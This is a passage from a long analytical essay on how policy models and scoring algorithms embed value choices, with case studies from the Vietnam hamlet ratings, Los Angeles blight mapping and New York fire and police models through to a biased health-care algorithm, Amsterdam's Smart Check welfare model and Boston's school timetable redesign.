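5 × 0.025 + 4 × 0.075 + 3 × 0.15 + 2 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.45 = 1.925

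which rounds to 2, a D. The real percentages came from a survey of officers, who disagreed widely. The designers dropped the most extreme replies and averaged the rest. The formula therefore treated the same answers in the same way everywhere, but it still relied on opinions about what a safe hamlet looks like.

The computer then combined the submodel grades two or three at a time. When it combined two, it averaged them and rounded down, so an A and a B made a B. Rounding down is cautious if commanders use the grade to decide where to send guards. But they also used it, along with other information, to decide where to bomb, which made a lower grade more dangerous for the people in the hamlet. Jeffrey had similarly argued that a doctor and a vet may need to judge vaccines by different standards.

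Dell and Querubin compared hamlets just below a grade boundary with very similar hamlets just above it. Falling just below the boundary raised the share of months with air or artillery strikes near homes by 5.4 percentage points over the next quarter, compared with an average of 28 per cent. During the 1969 trial, when staff calculated the grades but did not circulate them, the boundary made no difference. This is strong evidence that a rounding rule helped determine which villages the Americans hit.

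The strikes then worsened security, which lowered a village's next grade and made more bombing likely. Going from no bombing to the average amount raised the probability that a village had a Viet Cong guerrilla squad by 27 percentage points. It also made the local government less likely to collect taxes and reduced access to primary school.

Kocher and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion from data for more than 10,000 hamlets in late 1969. Among hamlets fully under insurgent control in July, 74 per cent of those bombed in September were still fully under insurgent control in December, compared with 51 per cent of those not bombed. Commanders bombed the places where the insurgents were strongest, so part of that gap probably reflects insurgent strength before the bombing. Dell and Querubin doubt that the earlier study's statistical method fully corrected for this. Their comparison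 at the grade boundaries is more convincing because it handles the problem better.

These studies are also evidence that the hamlet data contained real information. Kocher and colleagues point out that if advisers exaggerated government control everywhere, comparisons between hamlets would still work. Also, no one would have falsified the records to show that American bombing was failing. Dell and Querubin found the same pattern in separate military records and opinion surveys. *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam* (Kalyvas and Kocher, 2009) found that killings of civilians varied with each side's control of territory, much as existing theories of civil war predicted.

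The later researchers confirmed only part of what the overall grade was meant to measure. Kocher and colleagues used the index of enemy military presence and activity, and left out schools and land tenure. The data can help show where the Viet Cong were active, but they don't show how much a school should count towards "pacification", the official term for what the system was tracking.

Between 1970 and 1971, the military itself reduced the influence of the economic submodels on the overall grade, so a hamlet's grade could rise or fall even if every answer about it stayed the same. The National Archives' *List of Scanned Documentation* (2023) shows separate fields for the older and newer pacification ratings.

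### Secure from whom?

According to the National Archives, the system measured people's security from "North Vietnamese and Viet Cong harassment and encroachment". By that definition, a hamlet could be secure while American shells fell near it. The 1967 form had space for misconduct by friendly forces and harm from their operations, but only as "problem areas", which Pool and colleagues left out when they averaged the grades. The revised questionnaire covered air and artillery strikes near homes, and Dell and Querubin relied on those answers. Officials therefore had much of the information they needed to measure security as a villager would understand it. They had a military reason to define it more narrowly, since they wanted to know who controlled the countryside, but the word "secure" suggested more than that to anyone who read only the totals.

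Combining hamlets into a national percentage adds another problem. In an invented example, ten hamlets have 1,000 people each and six are secure, so 60 per cent of the population is secure. Bombing then drives everyone out of two of the other four hamlets and into camps beside a secure town. Accurate figures would now show that 80 per cent of the population is secure, even though no hamlet has become safer and 2,000 people have lost their homes.

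Some commanders wanted this outcome. Kocher and colleagues quote an American general who favoured blasting villages to drive their people into refugee camps: "No villages, no guerrillas: simple". But Dell and Querubin found that bombing caused little migration in the places they studied, so the effect on the percentages in those years may have been small.

In *Sensing, territory, population*, Belcher (2019) makes a more fundamental objection to the system, arguing that turning village life into data was itself a form of "epistemic violence". But this criticism could apply to almost any census, including one that helps a government decide where to build clinics. The charge that the grades were used to choose targets is more serious and better supported.

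### From the Pentagon to the city

Joy Rohde's history of American computational policy helps explain why budget categories, hamlet grades and maps of blight have so much in common. In her project description at the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, she calls the ambition behind such work a "cybernetic state", which would use computers to predict social change and manage society at every scale from a city to the world. Much of the expertise came from defence funding and defence contractors. Rohde follows RAND, whose fire project served New York, and the aerospace company Space-General, which worked with Los Angeles. She also traces a Pentagon-funded international relations project at the University of Southern California, which led to an automated conflict monitor in the White House by the early 1980s.

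Rohde mainly criticises officials and researchers for treating computation as the mark of sound policy, and so giving too little weight to case studies, ethics and what citizens knew from experience. The hamlet study supports her point about citizens' experience. The researchers found almost no relationship between the advisers' overall ratings and the villagers', yet still judged the system sound. But they did survey the villagers, and without that evidence the disagreement would be much harder to demonstrate.

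### Finding blight in Los Angeles

Los Angeles set up its Community Analysis Bureau in January 1967, with federal money, to find neighbourhoods showing early signs of decay. Being called blighted could have serious consequences for a neighbourhood, as the city had razed housing in Chavez Ravine in the early 1950s and was redeveloping Bunker Hill. Mark Vallianatos, who interviewed former staff, describes the bureau's history in a 2015 article republished by Gizmodo.

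The bureau needed its own data partly because the Census Bureau had stopped rating the condition of housing after 1960. The Census Bureau had found that trained inspectors would agree with only a third of its "dilapidated" labels. This disagreement was largely an error in the data, since the inspectors and the census takers were supposed to be applying the same category.

The bureau eventually held 550 kinds of data on the city's neighbourhoods. In 1974 its staff chose 66 of them, on subjects including income, ethnicity, education, housing and crime, and used cluster analysis to sort 750 census tracts into thirty groups. Cluster analysis puts places together when their figures are similar. The bureau said this let the data suggest their own "natural" grouping, but the groups depend on which figures the staff choose, as three invented tracts show:

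| | Old housing | Families in poverty |
|---|---|---|
| Tract P | 80% | 10% |
| Tract Q | 80% | 50% |
| Tract R | 20% | 50% |

Q differs from P by 40 points and from R by 60, so it belongs with P, the other tract with old housing. Suppose the staff add two more measures of hardship, such as unemployment and welfare payments, and the tracts differ on each by as much as they do on poverty. On the usual straight-line measure, Q is now √(3 × 40²), or about 69, from P but still 60 from R, so it belongs with R, the other poor tract. A planner might think of repairs after seeing the first grouping and jobs after seeing the second.

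The staff also gave the clusters names, including "the singles of Los Angeles", "richest of the poor" and "gracious living". A name like the last one includes an opinion about how people ought to live, but it also made the results easier for a council member to understand than a column of 66 numbers.

The bureau photographed the city from the air in 1971 and 1978 to judge the condition of more than a million homes. Three staff members scored each photograph from 1 to 10, looking at streets, rubbish, vacant land, plants, the size of houses and lots, and extras such as patios and swimming pools. They drove through a sample of neighbourhoods to check the scores. The bureau estimated that nearly 150,000 homes, or 13 per cent, were substandard. Most of these needed only minor repairs, and 4,807 were beyond repair.

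Two of the men who did this work still think it was a fairly accurate way to find housing that needed repair. But one of them, Gary Booher, conceded that "economic bias crept in", because the criteria favoured people who could afford gardens and pools. The bias came from a category that mixed the condition of a home with the wealth of its owner, so a sharper camera would not have removed it. Vallianatos adds that a garden of drought-resistant plants, which many Californians now consider responsible, would have scored badly.

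The bureau also found that three figures together were enough to identify the worst-off areas: babies' birth weight, reading scores in sixth grade (at about age eleven) and the age of housing. This was useful because a city can collect three figures far more cheaply than 66. But two of the three describe children, and demolishing old houses does not improve a child's reading. People who agreed on which areas were worst off could still disagree about whether those areas needed clinics, teachers or demolition.

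An early report by the bureau compared its work to a thermostat that measures the gap between the actual and the desired "City climate". The bureau's own recommendations were generous. In its first report on the state of the city, it called for family incomes above the poverty line, preschool places for all needy three- and four-year-olds, and 7,000 to 9,000 more low- and moderate-income homes a year than the city had planned. Residents could read these value choices and argue with them. Yet in 1970 the bureau's staff also wrote that technology generally leads to objective conclusions, whereas political conclusions are usually "subjective and emotional".

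The bureau had no power to carry out its recommendations. Its data became most useful after 1974, when the federal government began giving cities block grants for poor neighbourhoods. Romerol Malveaux, a former employee, credits the bureau with helping Los Angeles become the first city to receive one. The city spent the money on social services, streets, libraries and parks in low-income areas. Because the bureau had figures for each census tract, the city could find pockets of poverty in wealthy council districts that district averages would have hidden.

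Because the bureau had succeeded with grants, the city assigned the bureau's staff to write and administer applications. The staff then increasingly collected data to support aims the city had already chosen. In 1977 Los Angeles merged the bureau into a new Community Development Department.

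## Why were these projects abandoned, and which parts survived?

Los Angeles closed its Community Analysis Bureau after finding other work for the staff, and not because anyone objected to how the bureau defined blight. The other projects ended for many different reasons:

| Project | How it ended | Main causes | Part played by disputes over values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet optimal planning and OGAS | Never adopted nationally | Rival ministries, cost, weak computers and data | Economists argued openly over the goal |
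| Project Cybersyn | Stopped in September 1973 | Military coup | The coup's leaders opposed the government's declared aims |
| New York City-RAND Institute | Closed in September 1975 | Budget crisis, lost patron, hostile unions | Residents fought the fire company closings in court |
| PPBS in civilian agencies | Dropped in 1971 | Paperwork, separate accounts in Congress | Indirect at most |
| *Urban Dynamics* | Rejected by federal reviewers | Weak data, untested relationships | Critics disputed the goal in print |
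| Hamlet Evaluation System | Wound down as American forces left Vietnam | No further use for it | None known |
| Community Analysis Bureau | Merged in 1977 | Staff moved to grant applications | None known |
| One-child policy | Replaced in 2016 | Low fertility, ageing | Families resisted from the start |

Hidden value choices don't explain well why any of these projects ended. That explanation would require evidence that opponents found such a choice, objected to it and stopped the project because of it. Allende's aims were public, and the officers who overthrew him objected to those aims. New York's residents found out who would lose fire companies, but the judges let the closings go ahead.

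A value choice can also harm a project less directly. Agencies that found PPBS's single-purpose categories useless had little reason to defend the system in 1971.

### A project with one friend

The New York City-RAND Institute lost its support even though, by Green and Kolesar's account, its fire project cost about $500,000 a year and claimed to save ten times that. Mayor Lindsay had hired RAND without consulting the city's agencies, and some officials thought the researchers were spying for City Hall. Abraham Beame, the city's comptroller, had lost the mayoral election to Lindsay and thought local professors could do any worthwhile work more cheaply. After several years the institute recognised that it had no political support outside the mayor's office. Beame became mayor in 1974, as the city's finances were failing.

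Some of the strongest opposition was to proposals whose effects were obvious. Alarms peaked in the evening, but the city kept the same number of fire companies on duty around the clock. The firefighters' union defeated every plan the team devised to match staff to demand. The police union won a court case against a similar plan for patrol cars, which would have required more evening work. The officers affected could see the value choice in that schedule without an expert's help.

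### Lee's seven faults

The planner Douglass Lee wrote the best-known obituary for large policy models. His article "Requiem for Large-Scale Models" (1973) reviewed the American attempts of the 1960s to simulate how whole cities would grow. He compared what the modellers had promised with what planners got, and concluded that none of the goals had been achieved. For each goal, he thought, there was either a cheaper way to reach it or a more socially useful question to ask. Benenson (2012), in *The Revival of Urban Modeling*, lists seven faults:

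- Hypercomprehensiveness: modellers try to explain too much at once.
- Grossness: the inputs are coarse totals and averages.
- Hungriness: the model needs enormous amounts of data.
- Expensiveness: collecting the data and estimating the numbers costs too much.
- Mechanicalness: everything has to fit the narrow language of computation.
- Complicatedness: the makers cannot adequately understand their own model.
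- Tuning: the makers adjust the model until its results look reasonable. (Lee's own seventh fault was "wrongheadedness", a gap between what modellers say a model does and what its equations do.)

Models get complicated quickly as they grow. A model with 20 parts has 190 pairs of parts that might affect each other, and one with 200 parts has 19,900.

None of the seven faults is a hidden value choice, though tuning a model until its results look "reasonable" could hide one, because modellers judge what is reasonable by what they expected. Lee's remark about more useful questions, however, is about goals. He gives strong evidence against the ambitious models he reviewed, but little about the small ones he recommended instead.

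Kadanoff, who had rescored Forrester's simulated city, later came to a similar view of large simulations. In *Innovations in Statistical Physics* (2014), he wrote that very few of the largest and most expensive ones answer well-posed questions, and he called partially calibrated models "a form of argumentation". On that view, *Urban Dynamics* was an argument for slum demolition written in equations, which is legitimate to publish as long as readers know it is an argument. According to Benenson, Forrester came to regard comprehensive models as tools for learning rather than prediction. Benenson suggests that the best examples of such learning tools are the computer games SimCity and The Sims.

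City modelling continued after critics had declared it dead. Batty (1994), in *A Chronicle of Scientific Planning*, still considered models of land use and transport the best example of how a science of planning might develop. Cheaper computers and digital maps have since made such models much less expensive to build, but not easier to understand. *Mind the hubris* (2022) warns that as models grow more detailed, they become more uncertain and opaque and exhaust computing resources.

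### Following models into government

Martin Greenberger, Matthew Crenson and Brian Crissey followed a few models through actual political decisions in *Models in the Policy Process* (1976). Their cases included forecasts of the American economy, MIT's world models and RAND's work in New York. They found that modellers had no professional standards and that documentation was primitive, sometimes especially for models that policymakers were consulting. Orchard-Hays, in *On Complaints About Applying Models Effectively*, mentions American government surveys in which sponsors and users were dissatisfied that they could not properly use the large models contractors delivered.

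Greenberger and his colleagues wanted a new profession of "model analysers", who would test other people's models, probe their assumptions and trace where their policy conclusions came from. Stanford's Energy Modeling Forum, founded in 1976, has compared the results of rival energy models on the same questions ever since. Such comparison is a good way to expose value choices that the modellers have not noticed, because a minister with only one model cannot tell which results depend on its goal or on what it includes.

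Donella Meadows, who had helped make World3, and Jennifer Robinson compared nine models of national development in *The Electronic Oracle* (1985). They read each model's documentation and judged the model on five supposed advantages of computer models: rigour, comprehensiveness, logic, accessibility and testability. They also tried to find out what became of each model. They warned that their evidence was biased in the modellers' favour because they had heard much more from modellers than from clients.

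Modellers had never tested many of their assumptions. The research organisation Resources for the Future built a model of 185 industries for a presidential commission on population. A single run cost $56 in 1972 and could take more than a day to interpret. At one run a day, testing one of the model's many sets of 185 numbers would have taken about six months. The team had a year for the whole project and did no sensitivity tests, in which modellers change an uncertain input to see how much the result changes. The team was later unable to repeat its own runs.

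The tests modellers did run tended to favour what they already believed. They tried faster technical change but not slower, and more fertiliser but not less. In TEMPO, a model that an American aid agency sponsored to promote family planning, spending on family planning lowered birth rates promptly and in proportion.

Meadows and Robinson also found that modellers almost never wrote down their most important assumptions, which concerned the definition of the problem, the method, the boundary and what to leave out. They did not think modellers were hiding these choices on purpose, since the modellers were largely unaware of them. This is good evidence that value choices in policy models are often hidden. But hidden assumptions did not make clients reject a model, as their judgements of the nine show:

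| | Easy to follow | Partly | Very hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used roughly as intended | | Mexico V | KASM, CHAC |
| Pleased its sponsor, wider effect disputed | TEMPO | | |
| Met with some indifference | | LTSM | BACHUE |
| Dropped by its client | SAHEL | SOS | RfF |

Comparing CHAC and SAHEL suggests a better explanation, which is that clients seem to keep models whose values they already share, whether or not anyone has written those values down. CHAC, a model of Mexican farming, helped the World Bank choose between wells and canal linings by the bank's own standard of profitability. SAHEL, a model of West African cattle herders, was short and clear, but to accept its conclusions, American aid officials would have had to plan 200 years ahead, put ecological stability first and admit that their past spending had done harm.

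Nine models are too few to prove this. Meadows and Robinson admitted that they shared SAHEL's approach, which may be why they found it clear. Accounts of why SAHEL was rejected also conflict. An aid official said at least a dozen glaring errors made the preliminary report useless, while the modeller accused the agency of setting out to suppress the study.

Clients could also keep a model and drop an inconvenient result. The RfF team found that economic growth strained the environment more than population growth did, but the commission's report called for slower population growth and left out economic growth. President Nixon then disowned the commission, chiefly because it had recommended more liberal abortion laws. That was an open dispute about values and did not involve the model.

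Even the models that clients used did not last long. CHAC and KASM, a model of Korean agriculture, apparently fell into disuse once their makers left.

### The patrol car model

The Patrol Car Allocation Model, which the New York institute developed with federal money, lasted much longer. Green and Kolesar report that more than 40 American police departments received it, as did Israel's national police force and cities in Canada and the Netherlands. Most of them checked at least part of the model against local data and changed how they worked as a result.

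The model treats a precinct as a queue in which calls arrive at random and wait if every car is busy. Take an invented precinct with four calls an hour, each of which occupies one car for half an hour on average, so that two cars are busy on average. The standard queueing formula gives these average waits:

| Cars on duty | Average wait for a free car |
|---|---|
| 3 | 13 minutes |
| 4 | 2.6 minutes |
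| 5 | 0.6 minutes |

A fourth car saves each caller almost eleven minutes, and a fifth saves two. A police chief can choose a standard and have the program find the fewest cars that meet it, or choose a measure and have the program find the division of a fixed number of car-hours that scores best on it.

Police departments had favoured "hazard" formulas, which added up factors such as a precinct's size, crimes and arrests, each with a subjective weight. Richard Larson, an engineer who also worked with the institute, showed that these formulas did not work as commanders thought. A commander could give violent crime a heavy weight without learning how long anyone would then wait for help. The queueing model that replaced them therefore made at least one consequence of a value choice easier to see.

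The program also had a serious flaw because it assumed that each call needed only one car. Over 30 per cent of New York's calls brought more than one, so after the cuts of the late 1970s the program badly underestimated delays. Linda Green revised it at the department's request to correct this. By 2004 the police were running the revised program without using the correction, mostly to divide each year's recruits among precincts.

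The fire department's simplest model also survived, but its goal changed by accident. The firehouse-siting model could originally weight response times by how often each place had fires. That feature disappeared over the years, and nobody understood the old code well enough to restore it. Suppose closing firehouse X adds 60 seconds to trips to a street corner with 90 alarms a year, and closing Y adds 90 seconds to trips to a corner with 10. A plain average over the two corners rises by 30 seconds if X closes and 45 if Y does, which favors closing X. Weighted by alarms, the average rises by 54 seconds for X and 9 for Y, which favors closing Y.

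The department's analysts adjusted the output by hand to approximate the weighted figures. Mayor Michael Bloomberg's administration relied on the model when it closed six firehouses in 2003, and the fire commissioner said three months of later data confirmed the model's predictions. No official had decided that a corner with 10 alarms should count as much as one with 90.

Another surviving program suggests which fire companies should move to cover empty firehouses. On 11 September 2001, when more than 200 companies went to the World Trade Center, it helped the chiefs relocate several dozen others to protect the rest of the city. The surviving New York models handle vehicles, streets and emergency calls, which fits Benenson's view that models work well for physical objects whose behaviour people understand and have data on.

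### Which cases get a history

People rarely write books about projects that worked, such as a successful patrol schedule. *Land-Use Modeling* surveys five American metropolitan areas and draws on experience in twelve more cities and regions, from Chicago to Tel Aviv, but hardly any of those efforts are famous. The number of published papers is also a poor guide to whether models are still in use. Green and Kolesar found over two dozen articles on emergency services in the journal *Management Science* between 1969 and 1989 and only two in the following 15 years, although police and fire departments were still running the old models. Consultants had put some of them into commercial software and had no reason to publish the changes.

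Historians' selection of which failures to write about can create a false link between hidden value choices and failure. If 100 projects hide a contested value choice and 100 don't, and 60 in each group fail, hiding the choice makes no difference to the failure rate. But if historians write about 30 of the failures with a hidden choice, because they make better stories, and 5 of the others, 86 per cent of the failures they describe will have a hidden value choice.

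Accounts of success have the opposite bias because they often come from the people who built the models. Kolesar worked on both New York projects and Green revised the patrol car model, though both are frank about the model's later misuse.

Both kinds of history usually lack a comparison with what officials would have done without a model. Meadows and Robinson, like Forrester, wanted people to judge computer models against the mental models officials would otherwise use, but they thought anyone asking how a particular decision would have gone without a computer could only speculate. Without a model, a New York mayor closing fire companies under political pressure might have spared the districts that complained most effectively, which were unlikely to be the poorest. The patrol car model is easier to test, since researchers could compare waiting times in departments that adopted it with those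 in similar departments that kept their hazard formulas.

### Does survival show agreement?

Models and rules can last a long time even when people dispute the values in them. China kept its one-child limit for 35 years because the families who resisted it could not vote it out. New York used its siting model in 2003 despite demonstrations and hostile questions from the City Council. A model may also last because replacing it is expensive, or because few people know it exists. *Mind the hubris* lists "model attachment" among the dangers of building ever more detailed models.

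A sponsor may want to keep using a model in the hope of getting a particular answer. In 1981 New York's mayor's office asked Green and Kolesar whether patrol cars could carry one officer instead of two. They calculated that the city could use fewer officers but would need about 40 per cent more cars, and they recommended a limited trial because they doubted that dispatchers could send back-up quickly enough. By their account, the mayor's office wanted savings before an election. It withheld part of their fee and threatened to sue for the model so that another analyst could use it.

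Better evidence of agreement comes from places where people could refuse. In Buffalo, New York, the police union negotiated a switch to one-officer cars in 2003, after an analyst studied the plan and testified to the city council. In Grosse Pointe Park, Michigan, analysts used the revised queueing model to assess a merger of the police and fire departments. Voters approved the merger in a referendum, though they did not vote on the model's formula.

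## Do recent scoring and scheduling algorithms repeat the pattern?

In December 2017 Boston's parents, unlike the voters of Grosse Pointe Park, rejected a plan that analysts had worked on. The proposed school timetable met the school district's goals and would have saved millions of dollars, but parents objected to its aim. An American health-care algorithm that scored sick Black patients too low was easier to correct, because it used a bad proxy for an aim that few people disputed. Amsterdam's program for finding doubtful welfare applications, which the city gave up in 2023 after testing it for bias, had both a bad proxy and a disputed aim.

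### Cost in place of illness

Many American health systems use commercial algorithms to decide which patients should get extra help with complex needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used one, which predicted the cost of each patient's care as a proxy for how ill the patient was. But the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients have less access to care. As a result, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score.

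In an invented example, patients P and Q are equally ill, and each needs $10,000 of care a year. P gets all of it, but Q lives far from a clinic and gets only $6,000 worth. R is less ill and gets all the care he needs, which costs $8,000. If the programme has two places and gives them to the patients with the highest predicted costs, they go to P and R. Even a perfect forecast of costs would produce this result, so the programme would have to predict something other than cost to help Q.

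Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The algorithm's maker confirmed the bias on its own data, then worked with the researchers on a score that combined predicted health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84 per cent. In October 2019 New York's regulators told the parent company, UnitedHealth, to either show that the algorithm did not discriminate or stop using it. A 2024 federal rule required hospitals and insurers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination by such tools. These steps made companies and hospitals more accountable but are not evidence that today's algorithms rank patients better.

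*Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) recommends checking whether a proposed target also predicts related outcomes. Predicted cost fails that check when an analyst compares it with signs of uncontrolled illness. But the check depends on what the programme is for. An insurer that ran it only to save money would have good reason to predict costs, and would not regard Q's low score as a mistake. Even people who agree that the programme is for the sick may disagree about whether to prioritise the sickest patients or those who would benefit most from extra help.

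### How a team settles on a target

Teams often choose a target for practical reasons. For six months in 2017, one of the two researchers Passi and Barocas worked as a data scientist at a large American internet company. One of its subsidiaries sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan, and hoped to improve the "quality" of these leads. The definition of quality changed in three steps:

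- The managers agreed that a good lead was a person whom a particular dealer would finance.
- Few dealers reported whom they had financed, so the team turned to credit scores.
- The company had scores for only about a tenth of its leads, and only as ranges. Market research suggested that dealers were much more likely to finance someone with a score above 500, so the team tried to predict who was above 500.

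Many leads fell between 476 and 525, on both sides of the line. For these leads, the best models did little better than chance, and the company halted the project.

The team did not discuss the ethics of these steps. The target depended mostly on the available data, the price of better data and a law restricting access to credit reports. But the choice mattered to borrowers. Matching people with dealers would have given most borrowers some chance of a loan, but it would have reproduced the dealers' prejudices. A cut-off at 500 might have introduced dealers to borrowers they had previously overlooked, but it would have excluded everyone below it. Passi and Barocas do not think either version is obviously fairer.

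One commercial project is limited evidence about governments, though the researchers saw similar dynamics in the company's other projects. New York's fire analysts also chose a measurable proxy, response time.

### A label for suspicion

Amsterdam's caseworkers check each welfare application and send doubtful ones to investigators, who may demand bank records or visit the applicant's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to a city official quoted in *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025). In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would take over the caseworkers' first check.

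In its *Researchworthiness* entry in the Algorithm Register, the city said it wanted to spare people needless investigations, prevent the debts that build up when people receive money they are not entitled to, and keep welfare affordable. It hoped to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people from facing debt collectors.

Smart Check predicted whether an application was "investigation-worthy". The model learned from 3,400 past investigations, so in effect it predicted the judgement of earlier investigators. Lighthouse Reports, which analysed the model, found that the city admitted the label was open to subjective interpretation. The model used fifteen facts about each applicant, including assets and earlier benefits, but not nationality, sex or age. It flagged anyone who scored above 0.56.

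### Fair by which measure?

The original model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants show that whether it was biased, and against whom, depended on the measure:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
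| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and against Dutch applicants on the last. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

Meeting that standard would still leave the third measure unequal. The figures imply that about 530 of every 1,000 Dutch applicants, and 403 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, had nothing to investigate. If the model wrongly flagged 137 of every 1,000 applicants in each group, an applicant with nothing to investigate would have a 26 per cent chance of being flagged if Dutch and 34 per cent if non-Dutch. As long as the groups differ in the share of applicants with nothing to investigate, any model that makes mistakes will be unequal on at least one of the two measures. Earlier investigators may have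 partly created that difference, since they supplied the labels.

To reduce the bias, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among the cases labelled investigation-worthy, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to the others. Among the remaining cases, it did the reverse. This weakened the link between nationality and suspicion in the data. In tests, the shares of applicants wrongly flagged in the two groups became almost equal, but the gap on the last measure in the table widened. The gap between full-time parents and other applicants also grew, and the city had not checked for bias against parents.

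In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the model. The groups that were more likely to be wrongly flagged had changed:

| | Caseworkers | Original model | Reweighted model in the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| By nationality | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
| By sex | Women | Men, by 14% | Women, by 22% |

Some of this may have been chance. Suppose half the applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and 98 of 800 women. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven.

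The model also flagged more people than the city had intended, and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low. More than half of the training cases deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7 per cent of people. The city could have flagged fewer people by raising the threshold, and members of the team wanted another year to improve the model. But Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023, saying he would have found such a biased algorithm very hard to justify. By then the city had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

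Amsterdam then went back to its caseworkers, whose own bias the project had uncovered. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, objected that going back was also a decision. The Algorithm Register lists the model as out of use, but the entry, last changed in September 2025, still describes it as better than staff at assessing applications, a claim the pilot did not support.

### The welfare recipients' objection

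Amsterdam also consulted its Participation Council, a committee of fifteen that includes welfare recipients and their advocates. After the first meeting in autumn 2021, the council persuaded the city to use fewer variables and leave out age. But in March 2022 it called for an end to the experiment, which it said affected citizens' fundamental rights. It also considered the algorithm disproportionate, since only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead with the experiment despite these objections.

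Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, told the reporters that the council was too emotional about the benefits system and feared another scandal. The council had reason to fear one, because the Dutch government had resigned in 2021 after wrongly accusing nearly 35,000 parents of childcare-benefit fraud, in a scandal that involved an algorithm.

A more accurate model could have answered part of the council's objection, since one that flagged only the fraudulent 3 per cent would disturb fewer people than caseworkers who flag 7 per cent. But council members and other advocates also thought the city was working on the wrong problem. They wanted it to deal with benefits that lagged behind the cost of living, constant paperwork and officials' distrust of claimants. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city, asked why it did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled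 to welfare but had not applied.

The city let recipients influence how it built the model, but not whether to build it. Elected councillors had little more say. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to begin. She and a colleague later discussed how the money might have paid for more staff to meet people in person.

The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged*, which uses Smart Check as an example, summarises a study of what benefit recipients think of AI in welfare decisions. A hypothetical right of appeal increased their trust only slightly and did not change their basic opposition. This suggests that better procedures alone would not have persuaded Amsterdam's recipients to accept Smart Check.

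### The case against predictive optimisation

Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan make a broader case in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023). They criticise systems that use machine learning to predict what will happen to a person, or what the person will do, and base a decision on the prediction. They find seven recurring faults:

- A good prediction does not always lead to a good decision.
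- The target may not match what people care about.
- The people in the training data may differ from those the system later judges.
- Many social outcomes are hard for anyone to predict.
- Errors fall unevenly on different groups, and technical fixes cannot fully correct this.
- People have little chance to contest a decision.
- People may change their behaviour to get a better score.

The health-care algorithm clearly had the second fault, and Smart Check had at least the second, third and fifth. Wang and her co-authors conclude that people should presume such systems illegitimate unless their developers show how they have avoided the faults.

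Defenders of scoring can answer that the alternative is usually a person with many of the same faults. Since the psychologist Paul Meehl compared simple statistical rules with expert judgment in 1954, many studies have found that the rules predict at least as well on average. Sendhil Mullainathan, who helped uncover the health-care bias, has argued that biased algorithms are easier to fix than biased people. Amsterdam's experience partly supports him. The city changed its model's behaviour by reweighting the data, although the bias later reversed. But it has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias in the welfare process.

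*A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) proposes questions for a team to work through before deciding whether to build a system. This process is less demanding than a presumption of illegitimacy. It should help a team notice the problem with a target like health-care cost, but a team could answer every question about Smart Check's accuracy and still disagree with the Participation Council about the system's purpose.

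The presumption is more convincing when a high score leads to an investigation than when it leads to an offer of help. Researchers working with Chicago's health department built a model to find children at risk of lead poisoning, so that inspectors could visit their homes before the children were harmed. De Zwart's proposed algorithm would lead to an offer of money. Both could miss people who need help, but their false alarms would do much less harm than an unannounced visit from a fraud investigator.

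### Moving the school bell

Boston's school timetable did not depend on predicting what individuals would do. In 2016 the school district spent $120 million carrying nearly 30,000 students on 650 buses. It staggered school start times so that one bus could serve several schools. High schools tended to start earliest, although research suggests that teenagers learn better when school begins later. Poorer and minority families had worse start times on average.

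In 2017 a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) won the district's competition to redesign the system. Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2018), in *From School Buses to Start Times*, explain that their program searches for the timetable with the lowest total penalty:

total = w₁ × early high-school starts + w₂ × late elementary finishes + w₃ × bus costs + …

The district chose the goals and the trade-off weights. Besides these three goals, it wanted to prioritise schools with many special-needs students and distribute good times equitably. The formula could also have penalised any change from a school's existing time. The law professor Ellen Goodman writes in The Regulatory Review that the district considered "minimizing overall change in the system" but preferred other goals.

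An invented district with three schools shows how much that choice can matter. To share buses, the schools must start at 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30. A schedule loses 10 points if a high school starts at 7:30, and 6 points if an elementary school starts at 9:30 and so finishes late.

| | High school | Elementary 1 | Elementary 2 | Penalty | Hours moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present times | 7:30 | 8:30 | 9:30 | 16 | 0 |
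| Partial change | 8:30 | 7:30 | 9:30 | 6 | 2 |
| Full change | 9:30 | 8:30 | 7:30 | 0 | 4 |

If there is no penalty for change, the full change is best. If the penalty is between 3 and 5 points for each hour that a school moves, the partial change is best, and above 5 points the present times are best. Another timetable has the same score as the full change but moves both elementary schools by one hour instead of one school by two. The district would prefer it only if it counted a two-hour move as more than twice as bad as a one-hour move.

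Working out the bus routes for every possible timetable was impractical, so the MIT team estimated costs from how well pairs of schools could share buses. This proxy tended to produce timetables with too few early and late starts, which meant more buses. The team fixed this by adding a penalty that spread the times out. It could check the result by counting buses, but no such count could establish how much disruption a family should accept.

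### What Boston's families rejected

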